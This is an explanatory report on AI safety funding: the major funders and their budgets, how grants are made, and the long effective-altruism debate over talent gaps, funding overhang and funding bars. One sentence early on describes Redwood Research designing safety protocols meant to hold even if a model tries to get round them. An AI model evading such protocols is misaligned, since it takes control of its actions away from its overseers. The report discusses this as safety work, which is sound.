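# Can AI safety funders spend faster? Funding overhang, absorptive capacity and the quality of what gets funded

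## Who pays for AI safety work and what the dispute is about

AI safety is research, policy and field-building work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. AI companies do some of it in-house. Much of the rest depends on donations, most of which come from a handful of donors. Several of these donors have or expect far more money than they give away each year, and many of them think AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years, so they want to spend faster. People in the field disagree about how much good that would do.

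### What the work is and why donors pay for it

The technical core of AI safety work is alignment research. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines this as the study of how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight. Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, does related work, designing safety protocols that should hold even if a model tries to get round them.

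Much AI safety work is very different from this. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives examples including Cybench, a Stanford University test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on how fast AI is advancing. Think tanks such as RAND study how to stop thieves from copying a trained model. MATS, a training programme, pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors, and BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses that more than 4,500 people had taken by October 2025.

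The market underpays for most of this work. Good public data on AI progress, for example, benefits everyone, including those who never paid for it, so there is little commercial incentive to produce it. Some governments pay instead, but Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that governments move too slowly and that their AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. He said of the companies, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the AI resilience programme at the OpenAI Foundation, grants that companies invest heavily in the safety of their own models but still calls for independent institutions to evaluate them. Both men work in philanthropy and have some interest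 in thinking that it matters here, but their reasoning holds up, because a safety test is worth more to the public when the company selling the model does not control the tester.

Some outside money comes from states and companies. The Alignment Project, which the British institute runs, has pooled £27 million from governments, companies and philanthropists, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Its first round drew more than 800 applications, and the institute funded 60 of them. The programme is small compared with what the largest private donors give.

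### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest AI safety funder. It works on about a dozen causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, started in 2011. Coefficient's staff find, investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures or another partner pays for them.

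Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich donors, though it also runs its own funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SFF has few permanent staff and relies on a procedure called the S-Process. *Closing the LTFF* (2026), by the outgoing managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, explains that part-time evaluators rank the applicants, and each funder then decides how much to defer to each evaluator.

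The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the usual source of a first small grant. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, says the fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million in total. EA Funds replaced the LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, began giving to AI safety only in 2026.

The figures below come from the November edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, a small funder, says many of them are best guesses and warns that some rows overlap because funders also give through one another.

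| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund, now the Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The SFF figure for 2026 is based on grants the fund has already recommended in its main round. Longview's is a target from a hiring page that is no longer on its website. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but by November it had still not published a list of recipients. Its AI resilience category also includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

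Manifund tracks thirteen funders, including Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation, which each expect to give up to about $100 million in 2026. Its figures for all thirteen, overlaps included, add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient accounts for about 70% of the 2025 total and a bit over half of the 2026 total. These shares understate how concentrated the money is, because Moskovitz also contributed $29 million to the SFF's main round in 2026, nearly as much as Tallinn.

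Because AI safety funding is concentrated, one organisation's habits can set the pace for the whole field. Coefficient Giving has admitted that it was slow to see that technical safety research had become more valuable, and says it was glad that a smaller fund had moved first.

More money is probably coming. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, went public in the autumn of 2026. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* puts the charitable pledges at 5% of the company's shares, plus 80% of its seven co-founders' equity. Nobody knows how much of that will go to AI safety, or when.

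### How a grant gets made

In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's AI governance team, lists the need for a better system for reporting and tracking AI accidents as one of the gaps. A project to fill it can reach a funder in two ways.

A grantmaker finds, investigates and recommends grants. In passive grantmaking, they judge proposals from people who already want to build something, or renewals for existing grantees. In what Muehlhauser calls active grantmaking, no one has applied, so the grantmaker sketches an organisation that ought to exist, looks for a founder, and tries to persuade that person to take the money and adapt the plan to their own strengths. Muehlhauser says this takes far more staff time.

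Coefficient Giving has been moving towards active grantmaking. According to Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff put more effort into recruiting founders for projects that no good applicant had proposed as they came to expect transformative AI sooner. They also closed an open call for proposals to free up staff time. Coefficient's *Project Tailwind* (2026) falls somewhere in between. It is a public call for founders, but it lists initiatives the funder would like to see, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

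EA Funds argues that funders should let anyone apply, because a funder that starts from a view of what should exist will find people to build those things but miss ideas that nobody at the funder had thought of.

Either way, the accident-tracking project now has a founder and a plan. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* sets out what usually follows:

1. The investigator has a first conversation with the founder and writes a short note for senior colleagues, who decide whether the idea merits a closer look. Some teams skip this step.
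2. The investigator studies the plan, the budget and the likely obstacles. This typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the founder's time. Complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months.
3. The investigator writes up the case, and senior staff approve or reject it, often within one to two weeks.
4. Good Ventures or another partner carries out legal checks and pays. In 2024 the median wait for payment was 22 days for an American non-profit and 76 days for a university outside the United States.

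More than 99.5% of the grants that pass the third step are paid, so the funding decision is effectively made at that step. An ordinary grant under this process takes between two and six months from the start of the investigation to the grantee receiving the money.

Grantmaking can go much faster. Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. When the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman wanted to set up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, Coefficient approved an initial $10 million twelve days after the first conversation.

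Once the funder has paid the grant, its procedure is mostly finished, but the accident-tracking project has only money and perhaps one employee. The founder still has to find engineers and analysts, persuade them to leave other jobs, and get them working together before anyone outside sees a result. The investigator will probably check in about every six months. When the money runs low, renewing the grant requires another investigation, though often a quicker one.

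### Short timelines and the case for speed

In this field, a "timeline" is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. People with short timelines think it will probably arrive within a few years. In May 2026, Muehlhauser reported that many employees of leading AI companies expected AI to take over all of AI research and development within a year or two. Oehlsen's timelines have shortened too. She cites rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write code, AI companies' revenue growth and her daily use of the tools.

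Funders have a reason to spend faster because work meant to make the arrival of transformative AI go well has to happen before or during that arrival. Organisations are also slow to build. As Coefficient Giving puts it, "Organizations need calendar time to expand, hire, and make plans," so money today is worth more than the same money in two years.

The harm from delaying a grant depends strongly on how soon transformative AI arrives. Suppose, hypothetically, that a new research group needs six months to get its grant and another year to hire. If transformative AI is three years away and the funder starts now, the group gets eighteen months of work at full strength. If the funder waits a year, the group gets only six months, a loss of two thirds. If transformative AI is twenty years away, the same delay reduces the group's working time by about 5%.

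Oehlsen also gives a reason for speed that doesn't depend on when AI arrives. She expects a wave of new philanthropic money and wants organisations to be able to use it. EA Funds similarly argues that large donors can only write large cheques to organisations that somebody funded when they were small. The argument depends on the new money arriving, and it may not, or there may be less than expected, because much of the wealth behind it is tied to AI companies. Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, asks how exposed safety funding would be to a crash in those companies' value. One commenter in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) replied that it might not matter much, since funding would also be worth less if AI had stalled.

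A weak point in the case for spending faster is the assumption that more money can produce good research now. In the example above, a research group already exists and can hire people who are good at the work. Without such a group, paying sooner would not add eighteen months of useful research, even if the forecast is right. Most of the dispute is about whether this assumption holds, and it involves three questions.

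**Is money or people the limit?** Coefficient Giving states on a recruitment page that its biggest constraint is people, not funding. Muehlhauser says that failing to hire one more grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. This puzzled a commenter on his post, who has picked grants part-time for the SFF, because he could name five existing organisations that could each do some good with an extra $10 million. Muehlhauser answered that some organisations could use more money productively, but not productively enough to meet Coefficient's standard, and that others were waiting in a queue that his staff had no time to work through. The two are partly talking about different shortages. "People" can mean grantmakers, founders, or the researchers founders hope to hire, and a field might have plenty of one and hardly any of another.

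**Can the limit be lifted in time?** Even if people are scarce today, money might make them less scarce by paying for training and higher salaries, and by making it less frightening to leave a secure job. EA Funds thinks that the number of people who try to found something depends partly on how costly the attempt is, and that a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project runs. But training a researcher or building a team takes time, and the short timelines that make spending seem urgent leave little time for that or for learning to spend well.

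Money that a field cannot use well may do little harm if it stays in a foundation's account. If funders spend it anyway, it might go to weak projects, attract people who care more about the grant than about AI safety, or teach applicants that sounding alarmed helps them get funded. These harms are hard to detect because early-stage funders expect many of their grants to fail. The Transformative AI Fund, for example, expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and counts on an occasional big success to justify the rest. A long list of disappointing projects could therefore mean either that a funder has lowered its standards or that it is following its strategy as planned.

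## What "talent-constrained" and "funding-constrained" mean

The dispute over whether AI safety is short of money or people started within effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Much AI safety philanthropy comes from EA. People in the movement have argued about "talent gaps" and "funding gaps" since at least 2015, before the current wave of funding, often meaning different things by these terms.

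### Two organisations and a formula

The reference site Effective Altruism Concepts defines an organisation as more talent-constrained if access to skilled labour is the main thing limiting its work, and more funding-constrained if the main limit is money. The standard illustration, from the EA Forum's *Talent vs. funding constraints* page, is two organisations that each have ten staff and want to grow. One has $5 million a year but has spent a year trying to hire without finding anyone suitable, so it is talent-constrained. The other is funding-constrained because it has under $1 million a year, which only just covers its costs, and can't afford to hire the several talented people who have written to it asking for work. Most organisations fall somewhere between these two cases.

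"The main thing" is vague, though. The rich organisation could still use another $100,000 to buy computers or pay a recruiter. A donor or job seeker needs to know how much one more dollar would achieve compared with one more person, given what the organisation already has. Economists call this a comparison at the margin.

A simple formula shows how it works. Suppose an organisation's output Y depends on its money M and its people T as follows:

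Y = M^a × T^(1−a)

If a is a number between 0 and 1, 1% more money raises output by about a%. One more dollar then adds aY/M to output, and one more person adds (1−a)Y/T. The value of a dollar relative to a person is the ratio of these, aT/((1−a)M), so doubling the money while the staff stays the same halves that relative value.

If a is one half, an extra person is worth $500,000 a year to the rich organisation and slightly under $100,000 to the poor one. If a donor doubles the rich organisation's budget and it still can't hire, an extra person becomes worth $1 million a year, even though nobody's abilities have changed.

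The formula is only an illustration, and its assumptions are generous: everyone is equally useful, doubling both money and staff doubles output (so growth never strains the managers), and more money always helps at least a little. The most important assumption is that money and people are separate inputs, so the organisation can't spend M to get more T. Real charities spend much of their money on getting more people, and much of the argument is about how well that works.

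### The case for talent gaps

80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. In 2015 its co-founder Benjamin Todd published *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. Many people in EA were then "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. Todd argued that more of them should do the work themselves.

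He defined a cause as constrained by a type of talent if adding a paid worker with that talent would create much more progress than adding funding equal to the worker's salary. If the salary is $100,000, the rich organisation in the example gains five times as much from the worker as from the money, while the poor one gains about the same from either.

Todd's first argument was that EA began with people asking where to donate, so they looked for, and found, problems that money could solve. Foreign policy, for instance, might matter enormously, but a donor can't easily buy better relations between America and China.

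He also thought that most of the causes EA already supported, including AI safety, were short of people. Research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had won large grants for safety research and might not be able to fill all the posts. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million to the field. Coefficient Giving had added only $1 million because it judged that amount enough to fund the remaining high-quality proposals. Todd knew of other major funders who wanted to pay for safety research but didn't think there were enough researchers. He doubted that higher salaries would help much, because the skills took many years to gain and few people were interested.

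Todd expected the imbalance to grow. He estimated that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold in the next couple of years, and Coefficient planned to increase its giving from tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions. He knew of nothing that would increase the supply of people as quickly.

His most interesting argument is in a footnote, and he was especially unsure of it. A funder can pay an ordinary computer scientist to study the risks of AI, but it is very hard to tell from day to day whether the research is any good. So the funder wants people who care about the problem and will do the work well when nobody is checking. Once it has hired all of them, more money buys much less. This would explain how a field could be short of researchers when there are plenty of computer scientists, which simply saying that talent is scarce does not.

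80,000 Hours later came to regret the phrase. About three years after Todd's article, it published *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, mainly to clarify that fields are usually short of people with specific skills, and rarely of talent in general. AI safety lacked machine learning researchers who could do field-defining work and also understood the alignment problem, people who could run a non-profit with fewer than 50 staff, and policy experts with the standing to get influential government jobs. Such gaps often exist because the requirements are so narrow, yet "talent gap" sounds like an invitation to anyone clever.

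80,000 Hours also stressed that an organisation can be short of both money and skills, or short of neither and held back instead by a lack of managers or of good ideas about what to do next.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *The career and the community* (2019) that "talent-constrained" had misled many talented people, particularly recent graduates, who couldn't find EA jobs and became disillusioned. He worried that people would misread "skills-constrained" in a similar way.

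### What a recent hire is worth

Between 2016 and 2018, 80,000 Hours ran three surveys that asked leaders of EA organisations how much a recent hire was worth to them in money. The earliest, reported in *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017), asked how large a donation would leave an organisation indifferent between hiring and not hiring its latest recruit. The question didn't specify whether the donation was annual or one-off. 80,000 Hours concluded that the true median could be anywhere from $77,000 to $307,000.

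The next survey, in 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), asked how much money would make up for the loss if a typical recent hire had not been available to anyone for three years. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) instead asked leaders to imagine that the person had to stop working for three years.

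| Survey | What leaders put a price on | Answers | Median | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Latest hire | 12 | $307,000 | Not published |
| 2017 | Senior hire, three years | 24 | $1 million | $500,000 to $19 million |
| 2017 | Junior hire, three years | 23 | $250,000 | $30,000 to $1 million |
| 2018 | Senior hire, three years | 27 | $3 million | $380,000 to $20 million |
| 2018 | Junior hire, three years | 26 | $450,000 | $60,000 to $3.2 million |

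The leaders also rated how constrained they were on a scale from 0 to 4. In 2018 they averaged 2.8 for talent and 1.5 for funding.

These numbers circulated widely in EA, but they are weak evidence. The 2018 sample was 37 people, most of whom answered at a single leaders' meeting, and only two of them worked on global poverty. Many gave quick guesses. In 2017 several people answered one of the harder questions with the reciprocal of the number they meant. The median for a senior hire then tripled in a year, while the average fell slightly, from $8.2 million to $7.4 million. With about 25 answers, that looks more like noise than a change in the job market.

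Another problem is that the question measures the value of someone leaders had already found, trained and learned to trust. The next hire still has to go through all of that and may not work out. 80,000 Hours (2018) made this point itself in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire*, and the person who wrote the question conceded in the comments that the framing was probably a mistake.

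The answers are also ratios of the value of a hire to the value of extra money. An organisation that doesn't know how to use another donation will name an enormous sum for any decent employee, just as the person in the formula became worth $1 million when the donor doubled the budget. A median of $3 million could mean that senior staff are extraordinarily valuable or that extra money isn't much use, and the survey doesn't show which.

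Answers to another question from 2017 were much less lopsided. Eighteen leaders estimated how much more good their organisations would do over the next three years if they had twice the funding, or if they instead had twice as many applicants of the same quality. The average answers were 36% for funding and 48% for applicants. Using the formula, these averages imply that a is about 0.44. An organisation that spends $100,000 per employee would then value another person at about $130,000 a year, or a bit under $400,000 over three years.

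That is in the same range as the figures for junior hires and far below those for senior ones. So the leaders did think money was useful, and the huge valuations were mostly for a few experienced people, whom a formula with only one kind of worker can't represent. The fit is approximate, because twice the applicants doesn't mean twice the staff, and the median answers of 28% and 40% match the formula less well.

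80,000 Hours now advises against giving the hiring figures much weight. Later data is no more plentiful. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, which also asked about the value of different kinds of hire, received 25 responses at the forum and seven from other organisations.

### Would better pay solve it?

If a senior hire is worth millions to an organisation, it should be willing to offer more money. Jon Behar, who worked at the charity The Life You Can Save, made this objection in *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* in 2019. He argued that basic economics predicts shortages when employers pay less than people can earn elsewhere. He proposed calling an organisation talent-constrained only if it struggles to get the people it needs *despite offering competitive pay*. By that standard, the rich organisation in the standard example might not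 qualify, since the example doesn't include the salary it offers.

*An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* (2020) includes feedback from a reader who made the same point with onions. The reader said that a shortage of onions is always a shortage at a particular price, such as ten rupees a kilo. If an organisation can't afford to raise its salaries, the reader asked, isn't it short of funding?

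Behar's argument also explains why the shortage is mainly of experienced people. They give up more income by joining a charity than recent graduates do, and they are more likely to have children and a mortgage. Low pay should therefore attract plenty of junior applicants but too few senior ones. As predicted, EA leaders in 2018 reported the biggest gaps in areas that need experience, such as management and government policy.

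His remedy was a fairly modest increase in pay. If a good candidate could earn $75,000 at another charity or $150,000 in business, an offer of around $100,000 might win over people undecided between the two. It would still rule out anyone who insists on business pay, but far fewer people than an offer of $75,000 would.

The main reply is that raising pay costs more than it seems to. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an organisation with ten equally paid staff that raises salaries by 10% to attract one more person. If fairness requires giving everyone the rise, and the original salary was $100,000, the new recruit costs $110,000 plus $10,000 for each of the other ten, or $210,000 a year, about double the old salary.

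Three years at that price come to $630,000. The leaders valued a senior hire at a median of $3 million, so by their own figures a senior person still looks like a bargain. A junior hire, valued at $450,000, would be a much closer call. So either the leaders didn't really believe their figures or they thought higher pay wouldn't attract the right people.

In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked leaders who said they were short of talent whether spending more would help them hire, and many doubted it. One guessed that raising salaries by 50% might increase hiring by about 10%. Another said that qualified people "just don't really exist", and a third said their institution limited what they could pay. But some said they would raise salaries and spend more on recruiting, because many good candidates probably didn't know about the jobs.

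One leader also argued that higher salaries wouldn't attract the best people because the most suitable candidates are the most altruistic. This is a bad argument because, as Behar points out, willingness to accept low pay is weak evidence that someone can do the job. A commenter on his post added that low salaries may attract weaker performers along with dedicated ones.

In the 2016 survey, management teams spent an average of 9% of their time on hiring and 12% on fundraising, which also fits awkwardly with a severe shortage of people. To explain this, 80,000 Hours suggested that the organisations might be investing too little in hiring, or might think the right candidates weren't out there.

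The salary objection is right that a shortage only means something at a given price, but it is less convincing when it implies that every shortage is a shortage of money. Better pay can draw an experienced manager out of a company within months. It can't quickly create an expert in a field that hardly anyone has studied, as was roughly the case with AI safety research in 2015. Todd allowed for this from the start, saying that there is always some exchange rate between money and talent, and that the exchange is hard and slow in a talent-constrained cause.

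### Why organisations turn good people away

Many people found that employers who complained about a lack of talent did not readily hire talented applicants. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* describes applications for 20 positions in 2018 and early 2019, which took seven to eight weeks of full-time work and led to no offers. The pseudonymous applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications.

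The best evidence from the employer's side is Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, which describes a hiring round at Coefficient. More than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and seemed committed to the organisation's mission. Coefficient gave 12 people a three-month paid trial and hired five in all, one of them without a trial. Muehlhauser concluded that the pool of talent was strong but that Coefficient's ability to "assess and deploy" it was weak. In most cases the hiring team couldn't tell who would suit the job until about two months into the trial. Much of the work was also new, so Coefficient had no finished examples to show people and too little training material, and Muehlhauser thought completing these could take years.

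Other employers had a similar experience. Peter Hurford, who was hiring for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, commented under 80,000 Hours' *Survey of EA org leaders about what skills and experience they most need* (2018) that the quality of applicants had overwhelmed him. He turned down people he would have loved to employ, because he lacked the money and managers and didn't want the team to grow too fast. Behar agreed that money was the limit at his charity. The puzzle has persisted since 2018. *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* reports that each of the roughly 25 roles its author applied for in the first half of 2025 attracted hundreds of candidates, and that one attracted more than 1,200.

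High rejection rates don't by themselves show that talent is plentiful. If the same 200 people apply for each of 20 jobs, every employer rejects 199 of them, but a tenth of the applicants still find work. A high rejection rate can also reflect a shortage, because an organisation that needs a rare skill will reject nearly everyone. Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to found charities, filled only 17 of its about 20 places in 2019 because it refused to go below its minimum standard.

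A better explanation is that "talent" covers two job markets. One commenter on 80,000 Hours' post about highly valued hires suggested that organisations would take almost anyone who could already lead a research group or run operations, since they need little supervision. Junior recruits need a lot, and a manager can't supervise dozens at once. A shortage of senior people could easily exist alongside a queue of able junior ones, and help cause it.

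80,000 Hours gave a related explanation for slow hiring. The organisations in its survey mostly had fewer than 30 staff and could absorb only a few newcomers a year. New people also need time to earn enough trust to do high-stakes work, and one bad hire can undo the good done by several others. This is a reasonable defence of the employers, but it weakens the original claim considerably. If an organisation can't use the able people who apply, it lacks management, and another applicant of the same kind won't help it much.

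A commenter called AGB showed how much an applicant's value depends on what the runner-up does instead. Suppose the best candidate for a job would produce $500,000 of value a year and the runner-up $400,000. The best candidate adds close to $500,000 by applying if the runner-up goes on to do something nearly as valuable elsewhere, but only a little over $100,000 if the runner-up ends up unemployed or back in an old job. AGB had once assumed that runners-up would find other good work, but by late 2018 thought it more likely than not that they wouldn't.

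The argument resurfaced in February 2026, in a discussion titled *80,000 Hours says we need more people*. One participant said that needing more people to work on neglected problems didn't mean organisations had the capacity to manage those people. Another, Nick Laing, asked whether the field in that case needed more people, or needed more jobs first. The answer partly depends on whether money can increase management capacity. There are many experienced managers outside EA, so higher pay should help more with a shortage of managers than with a shortage of rare research skills, though outsiders still have to learn the field. Vetting capacity is harder to increase with money because few people can judge unfamiliar work, and by 2026 Coefficient was describing a shortage of such people among its own grantmakers.

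### No single answer for every cause

It was probably a mistake to ask whether EA as a whole was short of people or money. In 2018, *“EA” doesn’t have a talent gap. Different causes have different gaps* estimated that global poverty work needed about ten more people from within EA and $86 million, while animal advocacy needed more than 100 people. Its estimate for AI safety was about 50 people and very little money, since most projects were already well funded. The author wasn't very confident in the numbers, least of all the one for AI. A commenter pointed out that 50 people would be a very large gap if the whole field had only about that many.

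Todd agreed that each cause had its own needs. When 80,000 Hours called the overall landscape talent-constrained, he said, it typically meant that people in EA could generally do more good by working directly on the problems it considered most important than by earning to give. That is useful career advice for people who share those priorities, but it is a different claim from saying that organisations can't find staff, which is how many readers had understood it. The surveys had blurred the same distinction. A critic of the 2017 survey, commenting under *Survey of leaders in the EA community*, complained that it leaned towards organisations focused on the far future.

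The balance within one cause can also change quickly. In 2015 Todd named the campaign against factory farming as the main exception to his argument, because its charities had keen volunteers and no money to hire them. Two years later Lewis Bollard, who ran Coefficient's grants for farm animals, said the talent gap had become bigger than the funding gap, largely because Coefficient had started funding the field. This is what the formula predicts when funding grows faster than the number of people. Another commenter disagreed, saying most animal charities still paid so badly that the lack of talent was largely a lack of funding.

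AI safety organisations weren't all in the same position either. According to one commenter, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which worked on AI among other dangers, was short of money in 2018 while other AI projects were turning large funders away. The claim that AI safety is talent-constrained describes an average across such cases, so it can be true of the field but useless to a particular charity or donor.

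Todd's forecast held up better than his terminology. In 2015 he predicted that money would grow faster than the supply of people to use it, and by 2021 he estimated that it had.

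## Funding overhang: comparing money with the ways to use it

People in EA say a cause has a funding overhang when money for it grows faster than the supply of people who can use it, leaving donors with more committed money than they can currently spend at the standard they set. This compares all the wealth that donors intend to give to the cause at some point (a stock) with what they give each year (a flow).

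A funder has an overhang when it wants to give away more money than it can find good enough projects to fund. Having large assets and making small yearly grants doesn't show this. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion and gives away 3% of it, or $300 million, a year. Its assets would cover 33 years of grants, but if its investments earn 3% above inflation, it can keep giving at that rate forever, and may plan to. It has an overhang only if it wants to give, say, $500 million this year and can find just $300 million worth of projects that meet its standard.

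People easily miss the difference. In *Despite billions of extra funding*, from late 2021, Todd described small donors who had heard that EA had about $50 billion and doubted that their donations would do any good. The figure came from his estimate earlier that year.

### Todd's 2021 estimate

In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Todd tried to work out whether money or people had grown faster since 2015. He guessed most of the figures and asked readers to treat the result like notes from a podcast. He began by adding up the money donors had committed.

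| Donors | Committed ($ billions) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | 22.5 | 90% of Moskovitz's estimated wealth |
| Founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange | 16.5 | Mostly Sam Bankman-Fried's stake |
| Other donors to charities that GiveWell recommends | 3.3 | Present value of about $100 million a year |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 | Rough guess |
| Founders Pledge, a group of entrepreneurs | 0.8 | A quarter of $3.1 billion in pledges |
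| Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income | 0.5 | $2.3 billion in pledges, if 80% drop out |
| Other medium-sized donors | 0.5 | Guess |
| **Total** | **46.1** | |

Todd thought the total could easily be off by $10 billion. In a talk that autumn, which became 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, he said his funding figures could be off by a factor of five in either direction. Even the largest entry, which relied on Forbes's estimate of Moskovitz's wealth, was uncertain. *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* quotes Moskovitz saying in November 2022 that Forbes's estimate was about half of Bloomberg's, and that Bloomberg's was closer.

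He guessed that the total in 2015 had been about $10 billion, so committed money had grown 4.6-fold, or roughly 37% a year. Much of that growth came in 2020 and 2021.

Todd estimated the number of people from a survey in which members of the movement rated their own engagement from 1 to 5. Extrapolating from those who answered 3 or higher gave about 7,400 active members, 14% more than a year earlier. This growth rate was also uncertain. Todd had made about six estimates of it in 2020, ranging from zero to 30%, and thought there was a reasonable chance that the number of active members hadn't grown at all that year.

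Spending was about $420 million a year, up from perhaps $160 million in 2015, which is growth of 21% a year. Todd described this as just over 1% of the committed money, but it is 0.9% of his own $46 billion total. He had estimated the spending in early 2020, while the total included a valuation of FTX from July 2021. The ratio was low partly because the wealth had grown quickly and donors had not had time to spend it. Still, when EA leaders discussed spending in 2020, their median view was that donors should give away 3% a year, which would have been about $1.4 billion.

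To show what this meant for the overhang, Todd used what he called "semi-made-up numbers". He assumed that a fund can pay out 2% a year forever without shrinking, that EA donors employ 30% of the movement's members, and that each employee costs $100,000:

Overhang = 2% × money − 30% × people × $100,000

In 2015, $10 billion yields $200 million a year and salaries for 2,500 people cost $75 million, which leaves an overhang of $125 million a year. In 2021, $50 billion yields $1 billion a year and salaries for 7,500 people cost $225 million, which leaves $775 million.

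The overhang's sixfold growth exaggerates how far the balance between money and people had shifted. If both had tripled, the overhang would have tripled too, to $375 million, but the amount of money per person would have stayed the same. Only the remaining $400 million comes from money growing faster than the number of people.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as a use for money and how fast donors plan to spend. Todd's formula includes only the salaries of people in the movement and leaves out malaria nets, computers and outside academics. Replacing the salaries with the $420 million that donors were giving lowers the 2021 overhang to $580 million. Todd also noted that donors who wanted to spend everything within 30 years could withdraw up to 4% a year, which would raise the overhang in his example to almost $1.8 billion.

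His second method was to estimate the value of the movement's labour. He assumed that each person had 20 working years left, worth between $50,000 and $500,000 a year, which gave a total of between $7.4 billion and $74 billion. His central guess was $20 billion, less than half of the committed money, but the range is wide enough that the labour could have been worth more than the money.

Todd concluded that the balance had moved towards money, but his figures support this only if FTX is included. Without FTX, committed money comes to $29.6 billion, about three times the 2015 total, and in his illustration the number of people had also tripled. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and Fortune (2022) reported that Bankman-Fried's fortune was almost entirely gone.

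### Where the overhang was largest

Todd thought the overhang was largest in movement-building and in longtermist work, which aims to protect the far future. He counted AI safety as part of longtermist work. He was less sure that global health had an overhang.

His next article seems to contradict this. In 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), he estimated that AI received about $40 million of the $416 million that EA donors gave in 2019. About 430 highly engaged people worked on it, and he valued their labour at $43 million a year, based on a guess of $100,000 each. Todd called AI "balanced" and said that global health, with 44% of the money and 6% of the people, was heavy on funding.

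The two claims are compatible, because the second article compares a year's spending with a year's work and leaves out money that funders haven't yet spent. In the EA Forum version of the first article, 80,000 Hours noted that Coefficient was giving away its longtermist money more slowly than its global health money. Todd said donors needed longer to find ways to spend on AI safety because, unlike biosecurity, it had no existing professional community to fund. A cause can therefore have an overhang and still look short of money to the people working in it.

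By Manifund's count, Coefficient alone gave about ten times as much to AI safety in 2025 as Todd had estimated for the whole cause in 2019.

### From the overhang to the bar

Technology stocks and cryptocurrencies fell in the first half of 2022, and people began asking where the overhang had gone. Todd replied in July with *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'* (2022). He argued that the term wrongly implies there is a correct amount of funding. In his view, more money always helps, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before.

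A commenter, Vaidehi Agarwalla, pointed out that 80,000 Hours had a habit of popularising an idea and later asking people to back away from it, as it had with "talent gaps". Todd partly agreed, but didn't think anyone had chosen the wrong career because of the word "overhang".

He preferred to talk about the funding bar, the lowest value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. Suppose a funder has found five projects that cost $10 million each and would do 10, 8, 5, 3 and 1 units of good. It funds them from best to worst until the money runs out, and the last project it can afford sets the bar.

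| Budget | Bar | Total good | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| $20 million | 8 | 18 | 9 |
| $30 million | 5 | 23 | 7.7 |
| $40 million | 3 | 26 | 6.5 |
| $50 million | 1 | 27 | 5.4 |

A funder whose budget grows from $20 million to $50 million does 50% more good, and its bar drops from 8 to 1. The budget never becomes too large, but the last $10 million adds less than 4% to the total good. A funder that looked only at the value of its average grant, 5.4, would greatly overestimate the value of its next one.

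Todd thought real funding bars had moved like this, though less dramatically. GiveWell measures charities against simply giving cash to very poor people. Its weakest recommended charity was about 10 times as good as cash around 2015, 7 times in 2021 and 8 times in 2022. For longtermist work, Todd guessed that the bar fell from 10 units to 2, then recovered slightly to 3.

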